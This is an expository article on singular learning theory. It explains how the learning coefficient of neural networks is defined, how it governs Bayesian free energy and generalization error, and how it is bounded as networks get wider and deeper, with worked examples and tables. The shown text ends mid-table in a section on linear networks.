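# How the learning coefficient of a neural network changes as the network gets wider and deeper

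## What the learning coefficient measures

The learning coefficient $\lambda$, or real log canonical threshold, measures how complex a statistical model is in Bayesian learning. For the simplest models it is half the number of parameters. In a neural network, many parameter settings compute the same function, and $\lambda$ is usually smaller than half the parameter count, sometimes far smaller. It determines the penalty for flexibility in Bayesian model comparison and how fast the model's predictions approach the truth as the number of examples grows.

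Sumio Watanabe established both facts in work that includes the paper *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001) and the book *Algebraic geometry and statistical learning theory* (2009). This work grew into singular learning theory. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient $\lambda$, is known in algebraic geometry as the log canonical threshold, which measures how severe a singularity is. How $\lambda$ changes as a network gets more hidden units or more layers depends on the kind of network.

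### From a network to a probability model

Take a network that receives a list $x$ of $M$ numbers and returns a list $f(x,w)$ of $N$ numbers, where $w$ stands for all $d$ of its parameters together. To make a probability model out of it, suppose that the observed output $y$ equals $f(x,w)$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each of its $N$ entries. The probability density of $y$ is then

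$$p(y\mid x,w)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{N/2}}\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\|y-f(x,w)\|^2\Big).$$

The data come from the same process, with some function $f_0$, called the true function, in place of $f(x,w)$. The true function is realizable if some parameter setting makes the network compute $f_0$ exactly. The formulas below assume realizability and some technical conditions.

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability density that records how plausible each parameter setting is before any data arrive. After $n$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting gives to the observed outputs, and rescales the result so that it sums to one. This is the posterior:

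$$p(w\mid \text{data})=\frac{1}{Z_n}\,\varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid x_i,w),\qquad Z_n=\int\varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,dw.$$

The Bayesian prediction for a new input $x$ is the average of $p(y\mid x,w)$ over the posterior. Training by gradient descent instead produces a single setting of the parameters $w$, so the theory applies to it only indirectly.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $K(w)$ measures how far the model at $w$ is from the truth. It is the average, over data from the true distribution $q$, of $\log\big(q(y\mid x)/p(y\mid x,w)\big)$. With Gaussian noise it takes a familiar form. Write $y=f_0(x)+e$, where $e$ is the noise. The log ratio is $\tfrac12\|e+f_0-f\|^2-\tfrac12\|e\|^2$, which expands to $\tfrac12\|f_0-f\|^2$ plus a term proportional to $e$, and that last term averages to zero. What remains, as in Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency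 in learning theory*, is half the mean squared difference between the two functions:

$$K(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\|f(x,w)-f_0(x)\|^2 .$$

$K$ is zero exactly on the perfect-fit set, the set of all parameters at which the network computes the true function.

After $n$ examples, the model at $w$ assigns the data roughly $e^{-nK(w)}$ times the probability that the true distribution does. Parameters with $K(w)$ well below $1/n$ are still nearly indistinguishable from perfect ones, while those with $K(w)$ well above $1/n$ are effectively ruled out. The outcome of learning therefore depends on how much prior probability lies where $K$ is small, and on how fast that probability shrinks as the cutoff for "small" is lowered.

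### The volume definition

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all parameters with $K(w)\le\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero it behaves like

$$V(\varepsilon)\sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

for some constant $c>0$. The exponent $\lambda$, a positive rational number, is the learning coefficient. The whole number $m$, which lies between 1 and $d$, is its multiplicity.

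In simple cases, $\lambda$ is the exponent of $\varepsilon$ in the volume of the region $K\le\varepsilon$. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, starts with one parameter and $K=w^2$, where the region is an interval of length $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$. For two parameters with $K=w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) uses this case as its picture of an ordinary minimum. Each further parameter of this kind multiplies the volume by a factor of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$. A flatter minimum has a smaller $\lambda$. With $K=w^4$, the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$ even though the model still has one parameter. A small $\lambda$ means that a large volume of parameters almost fits.

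Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, proves that two other definitions give the same $\lambda$ and $m$. The first extends the zeta function $\zeta(z)=\int K(w)^z\varphi(w)\,dw$ to the complex plane, where its pole nearest the origin is at $-\lambda$ and has order $m$. The second uses Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which guarantees a change of variables $w=g(u)$ that locally turns $K$ into a single product $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$ and the prior, with its change-of-volume factor, into a positive function times $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest ratio $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that attain it together.

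The prior does not affect $\lambda$ as long as it is positive at the perfect-fit parameters. Aoyagi proves this by noting that such a prior lies between two positive constants near each of these parameters, and constant factors do not change an exponent. A uniform and a Gaussian prior therefore give the same $\lambda$. The exception is a prior that vanishes where the perfect-fit set is singular, such as Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice built from the model's own Fisher information. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior gives $\lambda\ge d/2$.

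A local learning coefficient is the same exponent computed inside a small neighbourhood of a single perfect-fit parameter. The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest local value, because the region with the smallest exponent shrinks most slowly and comes to hold almost all of the volume. For networks too large for hand calculation, researchers estimate local values by sampling.

### Free energy and generalization error

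The free energy is $F_n=-\log Z_n$, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and its prior give to the training data. A lower free energy means that the model predicted the data better, and Bayesian model selection prefers it. Watanabe's first main result is

$$F_n=nS_n+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

where $S_n$ is the empirical entropy, minus the average log probability that the true distribution itself gives to the observed outputs, and $O_p(1)$ stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) locates the result in the 2009 book as Main Theorem 6.2. The average of $S_n$ is the entropy $S$ of the noise, here $\tfrac N2(\log 2\pi+1)$, or about 1.42 for each output. Since no model can beat the true distribution on average, $nS$ is a floor common to all models, and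 the complexity cost is what comes on top of it, $\lambda\log n$ to leading order.

The form of the formula follows from the volume definition. Dividing $Z_n$ by the probability of the data under the truth and replacing the random log-likelihood ratio by its average gives $\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$. The factor $e^{-nK}$ is close to 1 where $K$ is well below $1/n$ and negligible where $K$ is well above it, so the integral is within a constant factor of $V(1/n)$, which is of order $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Its negative logarithm is therefore $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$, up to a bounded term. A full proof must also control the random difference between the log-likelihood ratio and its average, and the usual rescaling of that difference tends to zero divided by zero near a singularity. Watanabe's proof handles this with the same change of variables that defines $\lambda$.

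The second result concerns prediction. Let $G_n$ be the generalization error, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the Bayesian prediction on new data. The probability that the prediction gives to example $n+1$ is $Z_{n+1}/Z_n$, and taking minus the logarithm and averaging yields an exact identity, which Nagayasu (2024), in *Generalization Analysis on dependency of Model Complexity in Bayesian Deep Neural Network*, derives along these lines:

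$$\mathbb{E}[G_n]=\mathbb{E}[F_{n+1}]-\mathbb{E}[F_n]-S .$$

The entropy cancels, and the difference between $\lambda\log(n+1)$ and $\lambda\log n$ is about $\lambda/n$. So

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n]=\frac{\lambda}{n}+\text{smaller terms}.$$

Subtracting one asymptotic formula from another does not prove the error formula, because the bounded remainder could vary from one $n$ to the next. An early conference paper, Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, therefore states the formula only on the condition that the error has an expansion of this kind. *Singularities in Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2006) states it as a separate theorem, $n\,\mathbb{E}[G_n]\to\lambda$, under a somewhat stronger condition on the log-likelihood. A model with $\lambda=10$ thus has an average error of about 0.001 after 10,000 examples, however many parameters it has.

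### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics deals with regular models. A model is regular if the perfect-fit set is a single point and the Fisher information matrix at that point is invertible. For a regression network with one output and unit noise, the entry of this matrix in row $j$ and column $k$ is the average over inputs of $\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_k}$. At a perfect fit it equals the matrix of second derivatives of $K$. If it is invertible, $K$ is a bowl that curves upward in every direction, the region $K\le\varepsilon$ is an ellipsoid with volume of order $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, and

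$$\lambda=\frac d2,\qquad m=1 .$$

Here the complexity penalty is $\frac d2\log n$, as in the widely used Bayesian information criterion. Levine explains it by the size of the posterior. The $n$ examples narrow the parameters down to a ball of radius about $n^{-1/2}$, whose prior volume is about $n^{-d/2}$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) derives the same penalty from the length of a message. Recording a parameter as precisely as $n$ examples can determine it means rounding it to a grid of spacing about $1/\sqrt n$, and specifying a point on that grid takes $\tfrac12\log n$ units of information per parameter.

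In a singular model, different parameters give the same function, so the Fisher information matrix is not invertible everywhere. Watanabe's 2006 paper classifies almost all learning machines in use as singular, including neural networks, Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines. If the prior is positive on the perfect-fit set, $\lambda$ for a singular model is at most $d/2$ and often well below it.

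### A network with two weights

The smallest singular network has one input, one hidden unit without an activation function and one output. It computes $f(x)=abx$, with two parameters $a$ and $b$. Let the true function be zero, let the inputs have mean square 1, and let the prior be uniform on the square where both $a$ and $b$ lie between $-1$ and $1$. Then

$$K(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab)^2 .$$

The perfect-fit set $ab=0$ consists of the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024), which studies the ways matrices can multiply to a fixed product, uses the same pair of lines as its first example.

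To find $V(\varepsilon)$, write $s=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so that $K\le\varepsilon$ means $|ab|\le s$. By symmetry the prior probability of this region equals the area of $ab\le s$ inside the unit square $0\le a,b\le1$. For $a$ below $s$, every $b$ qualifies, which contributes an area of $s$. For $a$ above $s$, the allowed values of $b$ run from 0 to $s/a$, which contributes $\int_s^1 (s/a)\,da=s\log(1/s)$. Together,

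$$V(\varepsilon)=s\big(1+\log(1/s)\big)=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac{1}{2\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The exponent of $\varepsilon$ is $1/2$ and the logarithm appears to the first power, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. A regular model with two parameters has $\lambda=d/2=1$. The zeta function gives the same values of $\lambda$ and $m$. The integral $\int K^z\varphi$ is the product of $2^{-z}$ and a factor of $1/(2z+1)$ for each of $a$ and $b$, so it equals $2^{-z}/(2z+1)^2$, which has a pole of order 2 at $z=-1/2$.

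The numbers are easier to interpret alongside those of two regular models. One is $f(x)=cx$, with a single parameter $c$ uniform between $-1$ and $1$, which can compute exactly the same functions as $abx$. The other is $f(x)=ax_1+bx_2$, with independent inputs of mean square 1, whose two parameters change the function independently. The complexity penalties below are $-\log\int e^{-nK}\varphi$, computed for a true function of zero with the log-likelihood replaced by its average.

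| Model | Parameters | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Cost, $n=100$ | Cost, $n=10{,}000$ | Cost, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $cx$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| $abx$ | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| $ax_1+bx_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 13.4 |

When the true function is zero, the network $abx$ has a lower free energy than $cx$ despite having one more parameter, because the two networks have different priors over functions. If $a$ and $b$ are uniform on $[-1,1]$, their product $c=ab$ has density $\tfrac12\log(1/|c|)$, which grows without limit near $c=0$. The extra parameter therefore puts more prior probability near the true function. This gives a multiplicity of 2, which lowers the free energy by about $\log\log n$.

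If the true function is $c_0x$ with $c_0$ a nonzero number strictly between $-1$ and $1$, the perfect-fit set $ab=c_0$ is a smooth hyperbola, the density of $c$ at $c_0$ is finite, and the multiplicity drops to 1 while $\lambda$ stays at $1/2$. The learning coefficient and its multiplicity depend on both the model and the true function. In networks with activation functions, changing the true function can also change $\lambda$.

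The Fisher information matrix of this network is

$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant zero for every $a$ and $b$. The model is singular everywhere, since one can always multiply $a$ by a number and divide $b$ by it without changing the function. It is tempting to repair the classical formula by counting only the directions in which the function changes, that is, by putting half the rank of this matrix in place of $d/2$. Along the axes the rank is 1 and the repair works. At the origin the rank is 0, which would mean a model with no complexity at all. The explainer *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* rejects rank counting on the same ground, and measures effective dimension by the volume exponent instead.

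Watanabe's early conference paper contains a harder example, the network $a\tanh(bx)+c\tanh(dx)$ with a true function of zero. Near the origin, $K$ behaves like $(ab+cd)^2+(ab^3+cd^3)^2$, and a change of variables found by resolution of singularities gives $\lambda=2/3$ and $m=1$. A regular model with four parameters would have $\lambda=2$.

### Why width and depth are in question

In a regular model, each new parameter adds one half to $\lambda$, which adds $\tfrac12\log n$ to the free energy and $1/(2n)$ to the generalization error. A network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and one hidden layer of 10,000 units has two million weights. If it were regular, $\lambda$ would be one million, and doubling the width would double it. Levine cites a result showing that such counts explain little about large networks. A network with two layers of weights and $2n+M$ parameters can already fit any labelling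 of $n$ points in $M$ dimensions.

Large networks are singular, and their parameters do not each contribute separately to the learning coefficient. Watanabe's 2022 review gives two rules for combining learning coefficients. If $K$ is a sum of terms that share no parameters, their learning coefficients add, which is why $w_1^2+w_2^2$ has $\lambda=1$. If $K$ is a product of such terms, its learning coefficient is the smallest of theirs, which is why $(ab)^2$ has $\lambda=1/2$. The hidden units of a layer add their outputs, while successive layers multiply, but neither rule applies directly to a real network, because squaring the total error mixes the parameters of all the units.

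Algorithms can compute $\lambda$ for any given analytic model, but they do not show how $\lambda$ changes with the model's size. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, still writes that "it is unknown how λ depends on the size of the learning machine". The general inequality $\lambda\le d/2$ does not settle this, because $d/2$ grows with every added weight. A single upper bound for networks of every size must come from something other than the parameter count.

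## Four different limits on the learning coefficient

Four numbers are candidates for an upper limit on $\lambda$. The first is $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and it equals $\lambda$ for a regular model. The second is $C/2$, where the codimension $C$ is $d$ minus the dimension of the perfect-fit set, so $C$ counts only the directions that lead away from that set. The third is $D/2$, where $D$ is the dimension of the function space, the smallest linear space that contains every function the network can compute. The fourth is $d_0/2$, where $d_0$ is the number of parameters in the smallest network of the same kind that computes the true function.

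| Limit | What determines it | Does $\lambda$ stay at or below it? |
|---|---|---|
| $d/2$ | the network | always |
| $C/2$ | the network and the true function | always |
| $D/2$ | the network | under a condition on the perfect fits |
| $d_0/2$ | the true function, once the kind of network is fixed | depends on the activation function |

Of the four limits, only $d_0/2$ depends on the true function alone. The general claim that such a limit exists is weaker than $\lambda\le d_0/2$. It requires only that for each true function $f_0$ there is a number $B(f_0)$ such that $\lambda\le B(f_0)$ at every width and depth at which the network can compute $f_0$. In some networks, $D$ stops growing once the network is wide enough, so $D/2$ can serve as $B$. This $B$ is the same for every true function, however simple.

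Since $C$ is never larger than $d$, the limit $C/2$ is at least as tight as $d/2$. Where $D/2$ and $d_0/2$ rank among the limits varies from case to case. For example, suppose the network with two million weights described earlier is linear. Then $D/2$ is 5,000, because the network's functions are $100\times100$ matrices. A true map of rank $r$ needs $r$ hidden units with 200 weights each, so $d_0/2$ is 300 for rank 3 and 10,000 for rank 100.

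### Upper bounds from a single region

We can bound $\lambda$ from above using a single region of parameter space where the fit is good. Let $U$ be such a region, and let $V_U(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the parameters in $U$ with $K\le\varepsilon$. Since $U$ is only part of parameter space, $V_U(\varepsilon)\le V(\varepsilon)$. If $V_U(\varepsilon)$ is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^{\mu}$, then so is $V(\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda\le\mu$.

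The learning coefficient is at most $d/2$ because the region $K\le\varepsilon$ contains a ball whose volume is of order $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. Let $w_0$ be a perfect fit inside the region that the prior covers. Since $K$ is smooth, never negative, and zero at $w_0$, its first derivatives vanish there, and $K(w)\le A\|w-w_0\|^2$ nearby for some constant $A$. For small $\varepsilon$, the region $K\le\varepsilon$ therefore contains the ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon/A}$ around $w_0$.

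The limit $C/2$ comes from the same argument with a tube in place of the ball. Most points of the perfect-fit set are nonsingular, meaning the set looks like a smooth surface around them. Near such a point on the largest piece of the set, we can choose coordinates $(u,v)$, with $u$ a list of $C$ numbers, so that the set is exactly $u=0$. Then $K(0,v)=0$ for every $v$, and as before $K(u,v)\le A\|u\|^2$. The tube $\|u\|\le\sqrt{\varepsilon/A}$ has volume of order $\varepsilon^{C/2}$, because $v$ is free to vary. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) attributes this result to Theorem 7.3 of Watanabe's 2009 book and uses nonsingular points to get bounds for a wider class of models.

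It matters that $w_0$ lies inside the prior's region, because an edge can cut away part of the volume. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives the example of the function $xy^2$ near the corner $x=y=0$. Its volume exponent is $2/3$ on the wedge where $0\le x\le y$ and $1/2$ on the wedge where $0\le y\le x$.

For linear networks, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that $\lambda$ equals the bound $C/2$ at every depth, and for this reason they call these networks "mildly singular". In general $\lambda$ can be smaller than $C/2$, because $K$ may rise more slowly than a square away from the perfect-fit set. Kurumadani's 2024 paper gives a three-parameter example, a mixture of two binomial distributions. Near one perfect fit the set is a line, so $C/2=1$, but $K$ behaves like $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^4$ across the line, up to constant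 factors. The square contributes $1/2$ and the fourth power $1/4$, so the local learning coefficient is $3/4$.

$C/2$ is only an upper bound on $\lambda$, but the online essay *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* treats it as the exact value. The essay considers a network with one input, one output and 128 tanh units without biases, whose true function is zero. If all the output weights are zero, the 128 input weights are free, so the perfect-fit set has dimension at least 128 out of 256. The essay concludes that $\lambda=64$. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives a sharper bound from the most singular perfect fits, which is about 5.7 for this network. The essay also argues that real datasets are too small for the effect of $\lambda$ to appear, but this argument starts from a value more than ten times too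 high.

Even in small models, $\lambda$ can be noticeably smaller than $d/2$. Lin fits a nine-parameter model to a table of 132 patients with schizophrenia, sorted by length of illness and by how often relatives visited. In the model, a hidden two-valued variable links length of illness to frequency of visits. The exact free energy, up to a constant, is 273.2. The classical formula with $d/2=4.5$ gives 280.8, and the formula with the correct coefficient, $\lambda=3.5$, gives 275.9.

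### Lower bounds and the Hessian

A lower bound on $\lambda$ is an upper bound on the total volume of good parameters, so proving one requires ruling out a larger volume near every perfect fit, including the most singular ones. Checking a single perfect fit can be misleading, even in a network with ten inputs, one hidden unit, one output and no activation function. This network computes $a(b\cdot x)$, where $a$ is a number and $b$ a list of ten weights. If the inputs have unit variance and the true function is zero, $K=\tfrac12a^2\|b\|^2$. Near a perfect fit with $b=0$ and $a\neq0$, all ten weights in $b$ must be small for $K$ to be small, and the local learning coefficient is 5. Near one with $a=0$ and $b\neq0$, only $a$ must be small, and the local value is $1/2$, which is also $\lambda$. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) predicted that local values would not differ much among the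 perfect fits of deep linear networks, but these two differ by a factor of ten.

Finding the perfect fit with the smallest local value is itself hard. Lin conjectures that it is always among the points where the Taylor series of $K$ starts at the highest degree. The change of variables in Kurumadani's 2026 paper gives a simple product form wherever a certain matrix has full rank, which is enough for an upper bound. Proving equality would also require analyzing every region where the rank drops, to show that none gives a smaller value. For deep networks, even the codimension is not known exactly. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) finds an upper bound on a generalized codimension and expects it to be tight. A matching lower bound would need a full description of the solutions, and nobody yet knows all the symmetries of deep fully connected networks.

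One lower bound is simple, though it applies to one perfect fit at a time. Let $\rho$ be the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $K$, at a perfect fit. An appendix to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) argues that the local learning coefficient is at least $\rho/2$. The splitting lemma of calculus provides coordinates $(u,v)$ near the perfect fit, with $u$ a list of $\rho$ numbers, in which

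$$K=\|u\|^2+R(v),$$

where $R$ has no quadratic terms. Setting $u=0$ shows that $R$ is never negative. So $K\le\varepsilon$ forces $\|u\|\le\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the volume is at most of order $\varepsilon^{\rho/2}$. For the learning coefficient of the whole model, one must use the smallest $\rho$ over all perfect fits.

The same coordinates give an upper bound. Because $R$ is never negative and has no quadratic terms, it has no cubic terms either, since a cubic term would change sign. It is therefore at most a constant times $\|v\|^4$. The box $\|u\|\le c\sqrt\varepsilon$, $\|v\|\le c\,\varepsilon^{1/4}$ lies inside the region $K\le\varepsilon$ for a small enough constant $c$, so

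$$\frac{\rho}{2}\;\le\;\lambda_{\text{local}}\;\le\;\frac{\rho}{2}+\frac{d-\rho}{4}=\frac{d+\rho}{4}.$$

Lucius Bushnaq proposed this upper bound in the 2024 post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, after he couldn't find it in the literature. Lin's paper already had the same inequality as a corollary, stated for twice the learning coefficient and in terms of the rank of a Jacobian matrix, which equals the rank of the Hessian at a perfect fit.

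Bushnaq suggests that the two bounds together give a good idea of $\lambda$, especially when few eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero. But in an overparameterized network, almost all of them are zero. For the linear network with two million weights, $\rho$ cannot exceed $D=10{,}000$. At a perfect fit with $\rho=10{,}000$, the bounds are 5,000 and 502,500, and the upper bound roughly doubles when the width doubles. In a trained network, the rank also depends on the chosen threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero.

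### When the function space sets the limit

The limit $D/2$ holds if there is some perfect fit at which small changes to the parameters can move the function in every direction of the function space. To see why, choose basis functions $e_1,\dots,e_D$ and write the network as $f(x,w)=\sum_j c_j(w)\,e_j(x)$, with $c_j^0$ for the coefficients of the true function. If no nonzero function in the space vanishes on almost all inputs, then $K$ lies between two positive multiples of

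$$\sum_{j=1}^{D}\big(c_j(w)-c_j^0\big)^2 .$$

The condition is that the derivatives of $c_1,\dots,c_D$ are linearly independent at the perfect fit. These $D$ numbers can then serve as coordinates near it, alongside $d-D$ others that don't affect the function. In these coordinates, $K$ grows quadratically in $D$ directions and is constant in the rest. The local learning coefficient is therefore exactly $D/2$, so $\lambda\le D/2$.

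A linear network with one hidden layer and at least as many hidden units as inputs meets the condition for every true map. The first weight matrix can be chosen to have full rank, and then changes to the second alone can move the product in every direction, so $\lambda\le MN/2$ at any such width.

The functions a network can compute often form a curved set whose dimension $k$ is smaller than $D$. A linear network with fewer hidden units than inputs or outputs computes only the maps of rank at most $H$. These form a set of dimension $k=H(M+N-H)$, although they span the whole $MN$-dimensional space. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) treats this situation for networks with polynomial activation functions. If the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has rank $k$ at every perfect fit that the prior covers, then $\lambda=k/2$ and the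 multiplicity is 1. This holds even where the set of computable functions crosses itself. In one example the true function is a singular point of an eight-dimensional set, and $\lambda$ is still 4. A drop in the rank usually lowers $\lambda$. For the single unit $b\,a^p x^p$, Graziani finds $\lambda=1/2$ when the true function is nonzero and $\lambda=1/(2p)$ when it is zero.

Where the rank drops is known for one class of deep networks, those whose activation function is a power, $z\mapsto z^p$. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large $p$ the rank falls below $k$ exactly where some hidden unit is inactive or duplicates another, so that one could remove it without changing the function. In these networks $k$ is $d$ minus the number of hidden units, because each unit's weights can be rescaled in one way without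 changing the function. By Graziani's theorem, $\lambda$ is then $k/2$, close to the regular value $d/2$, for any true function that needs every hidden unit. With 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, $d/2$ is 55 and $\lambda$ is 50.

The theorem covers only very high powers $p$, above 810 for that small network and above 72,900 with a second hidden layer of 10 units. It also does not settle the case that matters for width, where the network has more units than a fixed true function needs. Some perfect fit then has a removable unit, so the rank drops there and the formula $k/2$ no longer applies.

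### A network in which the simplest function costs the most

The function-space limit can fail badly. Consider a network with $M$ inputs and one output that adds up the squares of its hidden units, with all output weights fixed at 1:

$$f(x,W)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}(w_h\cdot x)^2=x^{\top}W^{\top}W\,x .$$

Here $W$ is the $H\times M$ matrix of weights, so $d=MH$. The function space contains all quadratic forms in $M$ variables, and $D=M(M+1)/2$. The calculations below use only the volume definition of $\lambda$.

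Suppose the true function is zero. Multiplying every weight by $t$ multiplies the output by $t^2$ and $K$ by $t^4$. As long as the inputs do not all lie in a plane through the origin, $K$ is positive whenever some weight is nonzero. It therefore lies between two positive multiples of $\|W\|^4$. For 10 independent standard normal inputs, the multiples are 0.6 and 1.5. The region $K\le\varepsilon$ is then roughly a ball of radius $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ in $MH$ dimensions, and

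$$\lambda=\frac{MH}{4}.$$

This grows with the width without limit. It also attains the upper bound from the Hessian, since $\rho=0$ at the only perfect fit.

Now let the true function be $x^{\top}S_0x$, where $S_0$ is positive definite, meaning that the function is positive for every nonzero $x$, and let $H\ge M$. Every perfect fit satisfies $W^{\top}W=S_0$, so $W$ has rank $M$. A small change $\Delta$ in $W$ changes the matrix $W^{\top}W$ by $\Delta^{\top}W+W^{\top}\Delta$, to first order. To produce any desired symmetric change $T$, take $\Delta=\tfrac12WS_0^{-1}T$. The parameters can thus move the function in every direction at every perfect fit, and

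$$\lambda=\frac D2=\frac{M(M+1)}{4}$$

for every width from $M$ upward.

True functions between these extremes follow a mixed rule. Let the true form have rank $s$, and choose input coordinates in which it is $x_1^2+\dots+x_s^2$. Write $W_1$ for the first $s$ columns of $W$ and $W_2$ for the other $M-s$. A perfect fit needs $W_1^{\top}W_1$ to be the identity matrix, which is $s(s+1)/2$ conditions, and $W_1^{\top}W_2$ to be zero, which is $s(M-s)$ more. These conditions are independent, and each adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$. The rest of $W_2$, perpendicular to the columns of $W_1$, consists of $(H-s)(M-s)$ numbers that affect the function only through their squares and products. Each of them adds $1/4$. Rotating the hidden layer carries any perfect fit to any other, so all local values agree and

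$$\lambda=\frac{s(s+1)}{4}+\frac{s(M-s)}{2}+\frac{(H-s)(M-s)}{4}.$$

For 10 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the four limits compare with $\lambda$ as follows.

| Rank of true form | $d/2$ | $C/2$ | $D/2$ | $d_0/2$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 27.5 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2,507.5 | 27.5 | 25 | 1,263.75 |
| 9 | 5,000 | 522.5 | 27.5 | 45 | 274.75 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 50 | 27.5 |

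The simplest true function, zero, has the largest coefficient, and its generalization error is eventually about 90 times that of a full-rank form. This is because the network's units can only add positive amounts, so they cannot cancel one another, and no output weight can turn a unit off. To compute zero, each of the 1,000 units must shrink to zero separately. The example also shows that a low rank alone does not imply a low learning coefficient. Kohn and colleagues connect the two on the assumption that $K$ is exactly quadratic near the perfect fit. Here the rank is 0 and the coefficient is 2,500 at the zero function, while the rank is 55 and the coefficient is 27.5 at a full-rank form.

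If the output weights are also trained, $\lambda$ stays bounded as the network gets wider. Suppose the network computes $\sum_h a_h(w_h\cdot x)^2$, the true function is again zero, and $H$ is at least $M(M+1)/2$, which is 55 for 10 inputs. When every $a_h$ is zero and the functions $(w_h\cdot x)^2$ span all quadratic forms, changing the $a_h$ alone can produce any quadratic form. So $\lambda$ is at most half of 55, or 27.5, at every such width, and the bound in Kurumadani's 2026 paper gives the same number. For the network with 1,000 units, training the output weights adds 1,000 parameters but lowers $\lambda$ from 2,500 to at most 27.5.

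### The zero function as a test of the smallest-network limit

Even with trained output weights, $\lambda$ remains above $d_0/2$ when the true function is zero. The smallest network that computes zero has no hidden units, so $d_0=0$, and $\lambda$ would have to be 0 to equal $d_0/2$. But $\lambda=0$ only if the perfect fits have positive prior probability, so that $V(\varepsilon)$ does not shrink to zero. With an analytic activation function, such as a polynomial or tanh, $K$ is analytic, and an analytic function that is zero throughout an open region is zero everywhere. Hence $\lambda>0$ for any such network that can compute something other than zero. In Lin's hidden-variable model, $\lambda$ also exceeds $d_0/2$ when the two observed variables are independent. Four parameters are enough to describe them, so $d_0/2=2$, but $\lambda=5/2$.

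An analytic network can still satisfy the weaker claim with a larger number $B$, as linear networks do with $MN/2$. Tanh networks do not satisfy it for any $B$, because their coefficient for the zero function grows slowly but without limit as units are added. Watanabe's upper bound for wide networks is proportional to $H^{M/(M+1)}$, or $\sqrt H$ for a single input. A ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, is not analytic. If the data are bounded and the unit has a bias, it outputs zero on every example throughout an open region of weights. Such regions allow ReLU networks to stay within $d_0/2$.

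## Widening a linear network with one hidden layer

A linear network with $M$ inputs, $H$ hidden units and $N$ outputs gives the model

$$y=ABx+\text{noise},$$

where $B$ is the $H\times M$ matrix of weights into the hidden layer and $A$ is the $N\times H$ matrix of weights out of it. It has $d=H(M+N)$ parameters. Statisticians call the model reduced-rank regression, because a hidden layer narrower than the input and the output limits the rank of the product $AB$. Let the true function be $x\mapsto Tx$ for a matrix $T$ of rank $r$. The network can compute it whenever $H\ge r$, and $H-r$ of its units are then redundant.

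We know $\lambda$ exactly for this model at every width. In *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005) found $\lambda$ and the multiplicity $m$ for all values of $M$, $N$, $H$ and $r$. The theorem assumes that no linear combination of the inputs is always zero and that the prior is positive at the perfect fits. Aoyagi later extended the theorem to any number of layers.

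### The four cases

The true map needs $r$ units in each layer, which leaves $M-r$ spare inputs, $N-r$ spare outputs and $H-r$ spare hidden units. Which case applies depends on whether one layer has more spare units than the other two combined.

| Layer with more to spare than the other two together | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
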